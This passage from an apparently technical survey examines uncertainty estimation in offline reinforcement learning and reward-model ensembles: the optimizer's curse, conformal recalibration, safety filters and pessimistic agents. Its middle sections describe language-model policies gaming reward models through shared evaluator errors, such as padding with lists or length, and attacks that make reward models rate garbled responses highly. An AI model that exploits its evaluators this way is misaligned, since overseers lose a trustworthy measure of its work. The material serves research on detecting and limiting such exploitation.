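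The paper compares NEUBAY with many penalized and otherwise conservative algorithms on 33 datasets.

| Tasks | NEUBAY's average | Best average among the compared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping with narrower data, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 (methods with a model) |
| Ant mazes, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 (methods with a model) |

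NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. The paper describes it as competitive overall, which is fair for the first group but generous for the mazes. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor behavior or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

Stopping rollouts sooner made the results much worse. On the 12 running and hopping datasets, the average score fell from 80.1 with the threshold at the highest disagreement in the log to 69.6 at the 99.9th percentile, 45.1 at the 99th and 22.5 at the 90th. A lower threshold should protect more against model error, yet the failed runs had greatly inflated value estimates. As Sims and colleagues argue, relying on poorly trained values was evidently a greater danger than model error on these tasks.

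Adding a penalty with a small weight to NEUBAY barely changed its average score, while a large weight cut the average on the same 12 datasets to 57.4. But the effect varied widely between tasks. On the hopper data from a mediocre policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one.

### What a benchmark score can prove

A penalty can produce a high score without detecting any model error. On the walker's mixed mediocre and expert data, with true dynamics and therefore no model errors to detect, the agent scored 7.7 without an effective penalty and 103.5 with RAVL's minimum over value functions. A penalty on model uncertainty could produce much of its score the same way, by being larger far from the logged states.

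An agent can also score low when its ensemble detects unfamiliar actions well. In the bandit, the ensemble identified the unseen arm, but the penalized agent still did badly whenever that arm was the better one.

Tuning weakens the link further. An and colleagues chose the number of networks separately for each task. MSG's reported results use the best settings found for each dataset, and NEUBAY's designers tuned two settings per dataset by running policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. These scores show that some amount of pessimism works on a task, but a designer without a simulator would still have to find that amount.

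Comparing uncertainty estimates directly with errors, as Lu and colleagues did in their replay tests, gives better evidence that penalties detect model error. They found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, so penalties on simulated robots are unlikely to work only by regularizing values. Most likely they both detect model error and regularize values, in proportions that depend on the task. When the dynamics were exact, the cheetah barely needed a penalty, but the hopper and walker failed without one. The hopper and walker scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the penalty tracked model error.

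Experiments could separate the effect of general pessimism from the effect of ranking actions by error. A designer could shuffle the uncertainty estimates among equally unfamiliar actions, which would keep the average penalty the same but destroy the ranking. If the score barely changed, accurate ranking had not produced it. Yu and colleagues ran a related test with the true prediction error as MOPO's penalty, and it improved the results surprisingly little.

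## What happens when an optimizer searches against the estimate

Most of the correlations and coverage figures so far are computed over actions that no agent had selected. An agent that maximizes a penalized score favors actions that the model overrates by more than the penalty subtracts, so the action it chooses usually has a larger uncorrected error than one picked at random. Lu and colleagues' replay of exploitative policies captured only part of this effect, because those policies had been trained without a penalty.

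### The best of many estimates

Suppose n unfamiliar actions are equally good, the model's errors are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the uncertainty estimate correctly reports σ for every action. The penalty lowers all n scores by the same amount, so the agent still picks the action with the largest error. The table shows the average size of that error and how often the chosen action's true value is at least the prediction minus 2σ or 3σ.

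| Actions compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Margin of 2σ is enough | Margin of 3σ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 79% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | under 0.1% | 26% |

The estimate is perfectly calibrated in every row. A 2σ margin covers the error for nearly every randomly chosen action, but it fails nine times in ten for the action an agent picks as the best of a hundred. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions compared, and would reach only about 4.9σ with a million.

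Overrating the chosen action does no harm when all the actions are equally good. But if the agent knows that a familiar action is worth 1 and the unfamiliar ones are actually worth 0, with σ = 1 and a penalty of 1, it wrongly chooses an unfamiliar action whenever the largest error exceeds 2. This happens 2% of the time with one unfamiliar action, 21% with ten and 90% with a hundred.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations. Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward its prior expectation, and to pull noisier estimates more strongly. This requires knowing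 how noisy each estimate is, which is uncertain for unfamiliar actions.

Bidders in auctions face a similar problem, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimates the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit.

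### Correlated errors and uneven penalties

A single network predicts the values of all the actions, so similar actions usually have similar errors. If the errors of any two actions have correlation r, the average overestimate of the highest-scoring action is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, the average overestimate with 100 actions is 1.25σ instead of 2.51σ. The error that all the actions share doesn't affect the choice among them, but if it is positive, it can make every unfamiliar action look better than a familiar one.

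Correlation between ensemble members, by contrast, makes the penalty less adequate. By the earlier formula for shared errors, the estimate for the highest-scoring of 100 actions is about 1.1 ensemble spreads too high if five members' errors are independent, and about 5.1 spreads too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The penalty weight would need to be almost five times larger to compensate.

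A penalty that varies between actions can steer the search away from large errors, but only if its weight is high enough. Suppose 50 of the equally good actions have errors with a standard deviation of 1, another 50 have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and the uncertainty estimates are correct for both groups. The largest overestimate in each group is typically 2.25 standard deviations. At a penalty weight of 2, the top score is 0.25 above the true value in the first group and 0.75 above it in the second, so the agent tends to choose a more uncertain action even though the estimates are correct. At a weight of 3, the top scores are 0.75 and 2.25 below the true value, and the agent tends to choose from the first group.

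Variation in the reported uncertainty that doesn't follow the real error makes the winning score more inflated. Suppose all 100 actions again have σ = 1, with a penalty weight of 2. If the reported uncertainty is exactly 1 for every action, the winning score is 0.51 too high on average. If it instead scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the search also favors actions whose reported uncertainty happens to be low. The winner's reported uncertainty then averages 0.61, and its score is 0.93 too high on average.

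All of these figures assume that errors follow a bell curve. Learned models can also make rare errors that are far too large to fit that curve, and a wider search is more likely to find one.

### Ensembles of reward models

The most thorough measurements of the effect of searching come from language models. A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts how highly people would rate the response. It is trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly on the reward model, because asking people to rate every response would take too long.

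Here, each response is an action, and researchers can easily generate and score thousands of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the "true" score of any response. This model labeled the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

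Coste and colleagues then trained five much smaller reward models on these choices, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. The five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

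The experiments used two methods to search against these scores. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score, with n as high as 12,500. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to raise the score, and it ran for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. As n grew, the true score never started to fall under the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

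The decline in the true score was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not stop it. Coste and colleagues stopped it only by adding a small penalty on how far the language model's response probabilities moved from where they started. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it reduced performance considerably.

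The variance penalty changed which responses the search found. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the plain average, but only about 20% with the penalty. But low variance after training with the penalty is weak evidence that the responses are good, because the training directly rewarded low variance.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a similar decline on school math problems, which have definite answers. When they used a single reward model to pick the best response from increasingly large sets, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. When they added a penalty for each response's novelty, as estimated by a second network, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. The penalty was less effective on much harder problems from outside mathematics, which the second network had not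 been trained on. Accuracy on those problems fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters if ensemble members share a pretrained model. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, again varying the seed, to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they used preferences from real people on two of their three tasks.

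The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on responses that a search had selected. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also overrated its picks. Models with a different pretraining seed scored those picks significantly lower.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds accordingly did better. On a task of summarizing online posts, Eisenstein and colleagues used a single reward model and each type of ensemble to choose among candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with the single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with an ensemble that differed in pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences, so it may share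 some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better when a separate language model was the judge, but its judgments showed more decline under reinforcement learning.

Subtracting the standard deviation seldom beat plain averaging in these tests. Most of the benefit evidently came from averaging out errors that differed between members, and little came from penalizing uncertainty.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds shared errors, which reinforcement learning exploited. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after a model was trained on the ensemble to be a helpful assistant, roughly 50% of its responses were. A model trained to summarize posts doubled the length of its summaries, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes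 as improvements, so a penalty on disagreement would have done little to prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes responses far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Evaluators from different companies can also share a weakness. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using one of several larger language models as the judge. The share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to between 16% and 97% afterward, depending on the judge. For one judge, adding a length penalty kept responses short without lowering the score, so the extra length was unnecessary.

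Liu and colleagues also trained with two judges together. Averaging the judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307 on a medical benchmark, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Disagreement therefore helped them discard unreliable ratings, although it would not reveal a long response that both judges overrated.

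### A weak signal even before the search

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that shared pretraining was a problem. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To have a known ground truth, they trained a reference model on all the human choices and drew the ensembles' training labels from its predictions.

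For ensembles scoring summaries, the Spearman correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which the paper equates with explaining 13% of the variation in error. Lu and colleagues' correlations for simulated robots were higher, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries came from an existing dataset, so no optimizer had searched for ones that the ensembles overrated.

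A calibration test would not have exposed the weakness, because the ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They tested only summarization, but the later results on pretraining seeds support their explanation. In a common current design, the ensemble members share even more. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version in which the members are small networks that all take the output of one pretrained model as input, much like the heads on the ANYmal model's shared trunk.

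Very high disagreement may still be a good sign that a response is poor. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with the quality of responses, as scored by a larger model. For ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. For responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70.

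The higher figure comes from a case that favors the penalty. Bukharin and colleagues had rewarded that policy for responses that one reward model rated highly and the other rated poorly, and a disagreement penalty can catch such errors. A policy trained against the penalty would instead search for bad responses that both models rate highly. Many such responses exist if other reward models are as easy to fool as the three leading ones that Bukharin and colleagues attacked. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the reward models gave high scores to responses without punctuation or with random text in the middle.

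### What a finite search can exploit

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) sets a limit on how much a search can gain from evaluators' errors. Like the earlier formula, the analysis relies on the fact that disagreement reflects only the differences between the evaluators' errors, while any error they share stays in the mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. If five evaluators all give a response 8 points, its quality may be 8 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human check.

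Their guarantee applies to a search that generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Suppose the mean score's error varies between responses no more widely than a bell curve with variance v. Then, leaving aside any constant offset that affects every response to the prompt equally,

expected overestimate of the winner ≤ √(2v ln K)

expected loss compared with the best of the K responses ≤ 2√(2v ln K).

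For five evaluators whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the variance of their averaged error, v, is 0.84. If the search picks the highest-scoring of K = 100 responses, that response's score is expected to be too high by at most 2.8. Adding more equally correlated evaluators cannot lower this limit below 2.7, but reducing the correlation among the original five to 0.2 lowers it to 1.8. Increasing the search from 100 responses to 10,000 multiplies the limit by only 1.4.

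The bell-curve condition excludes rare, enormous errors unless v is large enough to cover them. It also requires knowing v, which depends on the shared error that can't be measured from the scores. Afrin and Shihab tried to estimate it on math problems with checkable answers. With 80 problems, the estimate was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.

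Penalizing disagreement also showed little advantage in their practical tests. In one, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five evaluators scored 32 responses to each of 120 math problems. Choosing responses by average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and adding a disagreement penalty gave 13. Only 3% of the language model's responses were correct, so this test could not have revealed a modest difference.

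The guarantee extends to an adaptive search, but only if the same limit on errors holds for each new response given the search's full history. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition. Once a language model has learned that lists score well, it writes more lists, and the average error of its new responses is no longer zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude training in which the condition fails. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious scores prevented a decline under best-of-n sampling but not under reinforcement learning.

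Most of the agents discussed here train a policy, so they also adapt to the errors they find. A planner that samples a fixed number of random plans, scores each once, and carries out the best one comes closer to meeting the conditions.

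## Repairs: better signals, recalibration and observed error

An ensemble can give a low uncertainty estimate for a bad action because its members started out too similar, its spread is wrongly scaled, or the world has changed in a way the inputs do not show. Repairing one of these faults usually leaves the others in place.

### Random functions that training leaves in place

Far from the data, an ordinary ensemble's spread is a side effect of its random starting weights. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes setting the spread on purpose. The designer gives each member a second network with random weights, its *prior function*, and never trains it. The member's prediction is the sum of the prior function and an ordinary network, which is trained until the sum fits the data. Near the data, the trained network cancels the prior function and the members agree.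 Elsewhere, training doesn't force it to do so, and the members can disagree.

In the log with a single example, at speed 1 and leap height 0, suppose the prior functions have random weights with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the assumed uncertainty about the true weights. Slight weight decay keeps the trainable weight on height at zero, so each member's total weight on height is just its random prior weight. Predictions for a leap of height 3 then have a standard deviation of 3, which matches the posterior, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary ensemble. The correlation between two members' errors falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The paper proves that the match is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise if each member also trains on outcomes with fresh noise added.

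No such proof exists for deep networks, and the designer still has to choose the size of the prior functions. One size may not suit every direction, as in the earlier example of height and tilt.

The paper's experiments tested agents that seek out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. In one, an agent had to choose correctly at each of up to 60 steps to earn a reward, and each correct step slightly lowered its score. Ensembles of 20 networks learned long versions of the task only if they had prior functions. Without prior functions, networks trained on data with no rewards can all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states they have never seen. Their disagreement then vanishes, which also makes it unreliable as a penalty for unfamiliar actions.

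*PEBL* (Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ensemble for offline learning, subtracting its standard deviation from the value as a penalty. It adjusts the penalty weight during training until the policy's actions are, on average, as uncertain as the logged ones. Because it matches only the average, many low-uncertainty actions can offset one very uncertain action. In the largest of three simulated mazes, PEBL scored 129.5 and the best competing method scored 6.2. On robot data from a mediocre policy, it scored 61.5, against 55.1 for COMBO.

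On expert data it scored 3.6, while imitating the log scored 107.0. Smit and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimate is not expressive enough for such narrow data. They saw a similar shortfall in two small video games, even though the value estimates there were not too high. They also did not compare against the same ensemble without prior functions, so it is unclear how much the prior functions contributed to the good scores.

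### Measuring novelty instead of disagreement

An agent can also estimate directly how unfamiliar an action is, without an ensemble. In *random network distillation* (RND), the designer keeps one random network fixed and trains another, the predictor, to reproduce its outputs on the logged states and actions. The penalty is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The random network's outputs have no meaning, but the predictor can usually match them only for states and actions similar to those it was trained on.

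Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that RND could not separate unfamiliar actions from logged ones well enough to be useful offline. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on data from a simulated walker and found that RND distinguished logged actions from random ones, and from logged actions with noise added, about as well as an ensemble of 25 value functions. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the random network. It may have been too small to match the random network even on logged data, but they could not confirm that this caused the earlier result. A predictor can also be too large, in which case it sometimes matches the random network on unfamiliar actions too.

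The agent still performed badly, scoring below CQL. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value function and trained the policy only to minimize the penalty. Since logged actions have the smallest penalties, the policy should have learned to copy them. But with most designs of the random network, the penalty stayed high and the policy sometimes moved further from the logged actions. The penalty was large for unfamiliar actions, as intended, but its gradient did not guide the policy back to familiar ones. They fixed this by having the state rescale and shift the features that the random network computes from the action.

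With that change, the agent averaged 85.2 on 18 running and hopping datasets, the same as EDAC and well above CQL. On six ant mazes it averaged 76.6, below MSG's 83.6. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that RND assigns its penalties inconsistently. They train the predictor on several random networks instead of one.

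Another approach measures how far a new action is from the logged data. *DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) passes every logged state and action through a fixed random network that outputs fewer than ten features. A new action's uncertainty grows with its distance, in those features, from its k-th nearest logged neighbor. To prevent feature collapse, *DARL* limits how strongly each layer can stretch or shrink distances. That limit holds for layers that keep the number of features the same. But a continuous map into fewer dimensions must give some different inputs the same features, so two very different actions could still look alike.

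RND and distance can rank the same actions differently. The table uses the two-feature log again. RND's random function has a weight of 0.7 on speed and −1.2 on height. The predictor has learned the speed weight, but its weight on height is zero.

| Input (speed, height) | Posterior standard deviation | RND penalty | Distance from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0), faster | 0 | 0 | 4 |
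| (1, 3), a leap | 3 | 13.0 | 3 |

Distance makes the faster step look riskier than the leap, even though the log already determines the faster step's outcome if the world is linear. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to measures of how rarely a state appears in the data, which can be unrelated to uncertainty about reward even in a linear problem. The objection depends on the linear model being right. If the robot's legs buckle above a certain speed, distance is the better guide.

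### Removing noise from an action

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, detect unfamiliar actions with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from samples of its data. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to an action, uses the network to estimate the original from the noisy action and the state, and measures the error. Suppose the logged actions in some state are +1 and −1, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If noise turns an action into 0.5, the network's best estimate of the original is 0.96. The error is 0.04 for a logged action of 1 and 0.96 for an unlogged action of 0. The method can therefore detect a gap between two familiar regions, where dropout often fails.

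The amount of noise affects which action has the smaller error. With a standard deviation of 2, the best guess would be 0.12, and the unlogged action would have the smaller error. Wang and colleagues draw the noise level at random from a range, which they say makes detection more robust. They label an action unfamiliar if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

DOSER then tries to separate useful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state. If that state looks familiar and its value is at least as high as the value after the best familiar action, the unfamiliar action gets a bonus. Otherwise the algorithm pushes its value toward the lowest possible return. This reintroduces the problem the detector was meant to solve. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot lands its leap upright and at speed, the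 agent could receive a bonus for leaping. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on an accurate dynamics model.

The average score on nine running and hopping datasets was 93.2 with the bonus and 91.6 when all unfamiliar actions were penalized alike, so most of the performance did not depend on the bonus.

### Toy tests of ensembles and dropout

In small tests in both works, ensembles and dropout did badly. Zhang and colleagues recorded an agent moving along a line in steps close to +1 or −1. Dropout gave nearly the same uncertainty to most combinations of position and step. The ensemble detected unfamiliar positions but not unfamiliar steps. In a similar task, Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble often classified unlogged steps as familiar, and that dropout was also unreliable.

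These authors were arguing for rival methods, and they treated distance from the data as the correct measure of uncertainty, which it may not be. Moving along a line adds the step to the position, so a model that has learned to add can correctly predict the result of steps it has never seen. If the ensemble members agreed for that reason, their low disagreement correctly indicated low error.

Zhang and colleagues also added noise to logged actions of the simulated hopper. Their distance estimate rose clearly at a noise level of 0.1, the dropout estimate hardly changed at any level, and the ensemble's estimate did not respond to small amounts of noise. But the 25 value functions in the test by Nikulin and colleagues responded to noisy actions, so the kind and size of the ensemble probably matter. Neither test measured whether the noisy actions led to larger prediction errors. Vakalis compared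 uncertainty estimates with errors in image models, and distance ranked the errors much worse than disagreement did.

### Recalibrating the size

If the ranking is good and only the scale is wrong, designers can correct the scale with held-out data. *Split conformal prediction* does this without assuming that errors follow a bell curve:

1. Set aside some logged cases and train the model on the rest.
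2. Compute the model's error on each of the n cases set aside.
3. Sort the errors and choose the share 1 − δ of new errors that the margin should cover.
4. Take the error at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin.

Suppose a robot's model has errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 centimeters on nine held-out steps, and the engineers want 80% coverage. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 1.1 centimeters. The error on a tenth step is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the margin.

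Engineers can also divide each error by the ensemble's spread before sorting. If the procedure then gives 6.6, they multiply every spread by 6.6. Singh's rescaling by horizon was a similar correction. Because the multiplier is the same for every action, it doesn't change how the actions rank by spread. It does account for errors that all members share on logged actions, because step 2 compares predictions with real outcomes.

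*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state. It trains an ensemble of networks to estimate V(s), the value of a state, from logged actions only. It then computes the gap |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| for each held-out step, takes a high quantile q̂ of these gaps, and divides the ensemble's disagreement in each state by q̂. Where the result is large, UNIQ bases the state's value less on the best logged actions and more on ordinary ones.

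The conformal guarantee covers the gaps, but UNIQ applies q̂ to the disagreement. If the ensemble members' values differed by constant amounts, the disagreement could be 5 in every logged state while every gap stayed below 1. Upadhyay therefore describes q̂ as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee". Random rewards also widen the gaps and raise q̂, which makes the agent less cautious for a reason unrelated to its epistemic uncertainty.

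UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine datasets, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, the algorithm it extends, and 92.9 for EDAC. In a single run on hopper data recorded during learning, removing the calibration lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. This is weak evidence, because the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main comparison, so results evidently varied widely with the run or its settings.

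UNIQ also subtracts a multiple of the uncalibrated disagreement from its value targets, and no single weight suited every dataset. On the same hopper data, a weight of 1 scored 13.7 and a weight of 0 scored 58.1. On data from a mediocre hopper policy, a weight of 1 scored higher, with 54.9 against 45.4 for a weight of 0.

### When the new case is not like the old ones

Split conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new case's error has an equal chance of each rank among the ten errors only if this holds. A random split of the log makes the nine held-out steps exchangeable with other logged steps, but not with a leap, whose error could be 200 centimeters whatever the held-out errors were.

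Even familiar actions stop being exchangeable with random logged actions once a policy selects among them. As the earlier bell-curve example showed, a margin that covers nearly all random actions can fail for most actions chosen for scoring highest among many. Calibrating on random logged actions would not reveal this failure.

Upadhyay discusses two extensions that UNIQ does not use. One gives more weight to calibration cases whose actions the new policy takes more often than the log does. If the policy takes brisk steps three times as often, each brisk step in the calibration set counts three times. The calibration set contains no leaps, so there is nothing to reweight for them. The other extension keeps adjusting the margin while the agent acts, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. It does not assume exchangeability, but it requires observed outcomes and controls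 only the long-run share of misses.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

*When World Models Lie* uses this running adjustment in a robot's safety filter. After each action, the encoder converts the new image into a latent state, and the filter measures its distance from the latent state that the world model predicted. The filter uses recent distances to set a radius. Before the next action, it searches the latent states within that radius of the next predicted state for the one with the lowest *safety value*, a learned estimate of how well the robot can still avoid failure. If that value is too low, a backup policy takes control.

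In most of the experiments, the target miss rate was 20%, where a miss is an error larger than the radius. After a miss, the filter lowers its working miss rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. After a success, it raises the rate by 0.01, so four successes offset one miss. A cap on the radius, chosen from calibration runs, keeps the search near states the model has learned.

In one simulation, the researchers trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. The observed error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, as it had on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

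Another filter in the comparison checked whether the safety value matched its update target. The filter's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Because the researchers had trained both quantities in the same faulty model, the two could match and both be wrong.

In the hardware test's 480 runs, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. The researchers replayed recorded movements, some of which had ended in failure, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter based on ensemble disagreement also prevented many failures, because the violent movement was unfamiliar. When the world model received delayed images, the best rival prevented 50% fewer failures than the new filter. Disagreement was sometimes too high. In a simulated arm task, it triggered the backup policy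 so often that the robot stalled, although the disagreement filter had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the model.

The filter's guarantee is loose. With the simulated arm's settings, it limits the share of misses over T steps to 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T with at least 95% probability, which is 47% over 100 steps and about 32% over 1,000. The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but the filter can violate this assumption by steering the robot into recovery movements absent from those runs. The guarantee applies to prediction errors and does not limit how often accidents happen.

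The main drawback is that the error can be measured only after the action. A car can enter a slippery zone, produce a large error and still have room to turn, but a robot that walks normally and then leaps produces no warning until it has left the ground. The paper therefore calls its method reactive. Comparing predicted and observed states also depends on the encoder. If the latent state omits a hidden obstacle, both states will omit it, and the error can stay small until the collision.

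### Predicting hallucinations and collecting the missing data

Some signals need only one model and are available before the action. Hansen and Wang use *hallucination* for imagined video that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics, and they distinguish three kinds. The encoder and decoder may reproduce a scene incorrectly, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of one from training. The dynamics model may ignore the action. A long rollout may produce an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

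They compute three signals. The *round-trip residual* is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. *Flow instability* is how much the prediction moves during the last steps of its computation. The third is the spread across different random noise, described earlier. All three are computed from the model's output, so they could miss a mistake that is stable and looks ordinary. For example, if the model imagines a fallen robot walking normally, the image might be clean and the residual small.

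The signals can also guide data collection. On ten tasks not used in training, Hansen and Wang sent an agent toward rollouts with high residuals and recorded 50 episodes per task. After further training on these ten tasks and ten familiar ones, the average planning score on the new tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Data from experts or from people playing raised it to 0.362, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.228.

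More data address the cause of the uncertainty, whereas a penalty only discourages uncertain actions. To collect the data, an agent tries the actions whose outcomes its model predicts least accurately, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a robot. Even without new data, sampling all training tasks equally often, instead of favoring those with more frames, slightly improved the rollouts. The model had 350 million parameters and all the tasks were simulated, so Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results carry over to larger models or real robots.

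### Which faults each repair could detect

The table compares the repairs on three cases: an input unlike the data, a world that has changed but looks the same, and an error that every ensemble member makes.

| Repair | Unfamiliar input | Changed world, familiar input | Error that all members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized priors | Usually | No | Only if missing data caused it |
| Random network distillation | Usually | No | Only if the input is unfamiliar |
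| Distance or diffusion | Usually | No | Only if the input is unfamiliar |
| Conformal recalibration | No | Only with new outcomes | On average, for logged actions |
| Observed error | After the action | After the action | After the action, if the sensors show it |
| Hallucination predictors | Often | No | Only if the model's output is unstable or re-encodes badly |

The entries in the middle column follow from each method's inputs. As in Khan and Šiljak's open-loop rollouts, no estimate can distinguish a normal floor from an icy one if its inputs are the same for both. A history of recent movement can help because it will include the robot's feet slipping on the ice, but only if the model uses it.

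A novelty signal and a monitor of observed error therefore complement each other. The novelty signal could stop the robot's first leap, and the monitor could slow the robot after its first slip on ice. Neither would prevent a fall on the robot's first step onto ice if the step is familiar and the ice looks like ordinary floor.

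## What a fallible estimate means for preventing catastrophic actions

A safeguard against permanent mistakes has to work the first time. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that is, in theory, cautious enough for this. They prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose, it never causes an event that has not happened before.

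### An agent that keeps every unrefuted warning

Instead of a few networks, the agent has a list of world models, which may be infinite. Each model ν starts with a prior weight w(ν), and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every observation. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps the models with the most weight until their total exceeds β, for example 0.99.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
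3. It chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It lets a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) act instead if even the best worst case is zero. It also does so at times when the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

Let μ be the true environment and E an event, such as the robot destroying itself. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes E for the first time, where

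δ = (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Only the mentor might cause it. The designers do not have to describe E or even be able to recognize it.

The theorem assumes the list contains μ and a warning model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. Cohen and Hutter satisfy this assumption by listing every model a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. Adding a detector for E to the program for μ gives a program for μ_E, which is also on the list if E is easy enough to detect. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

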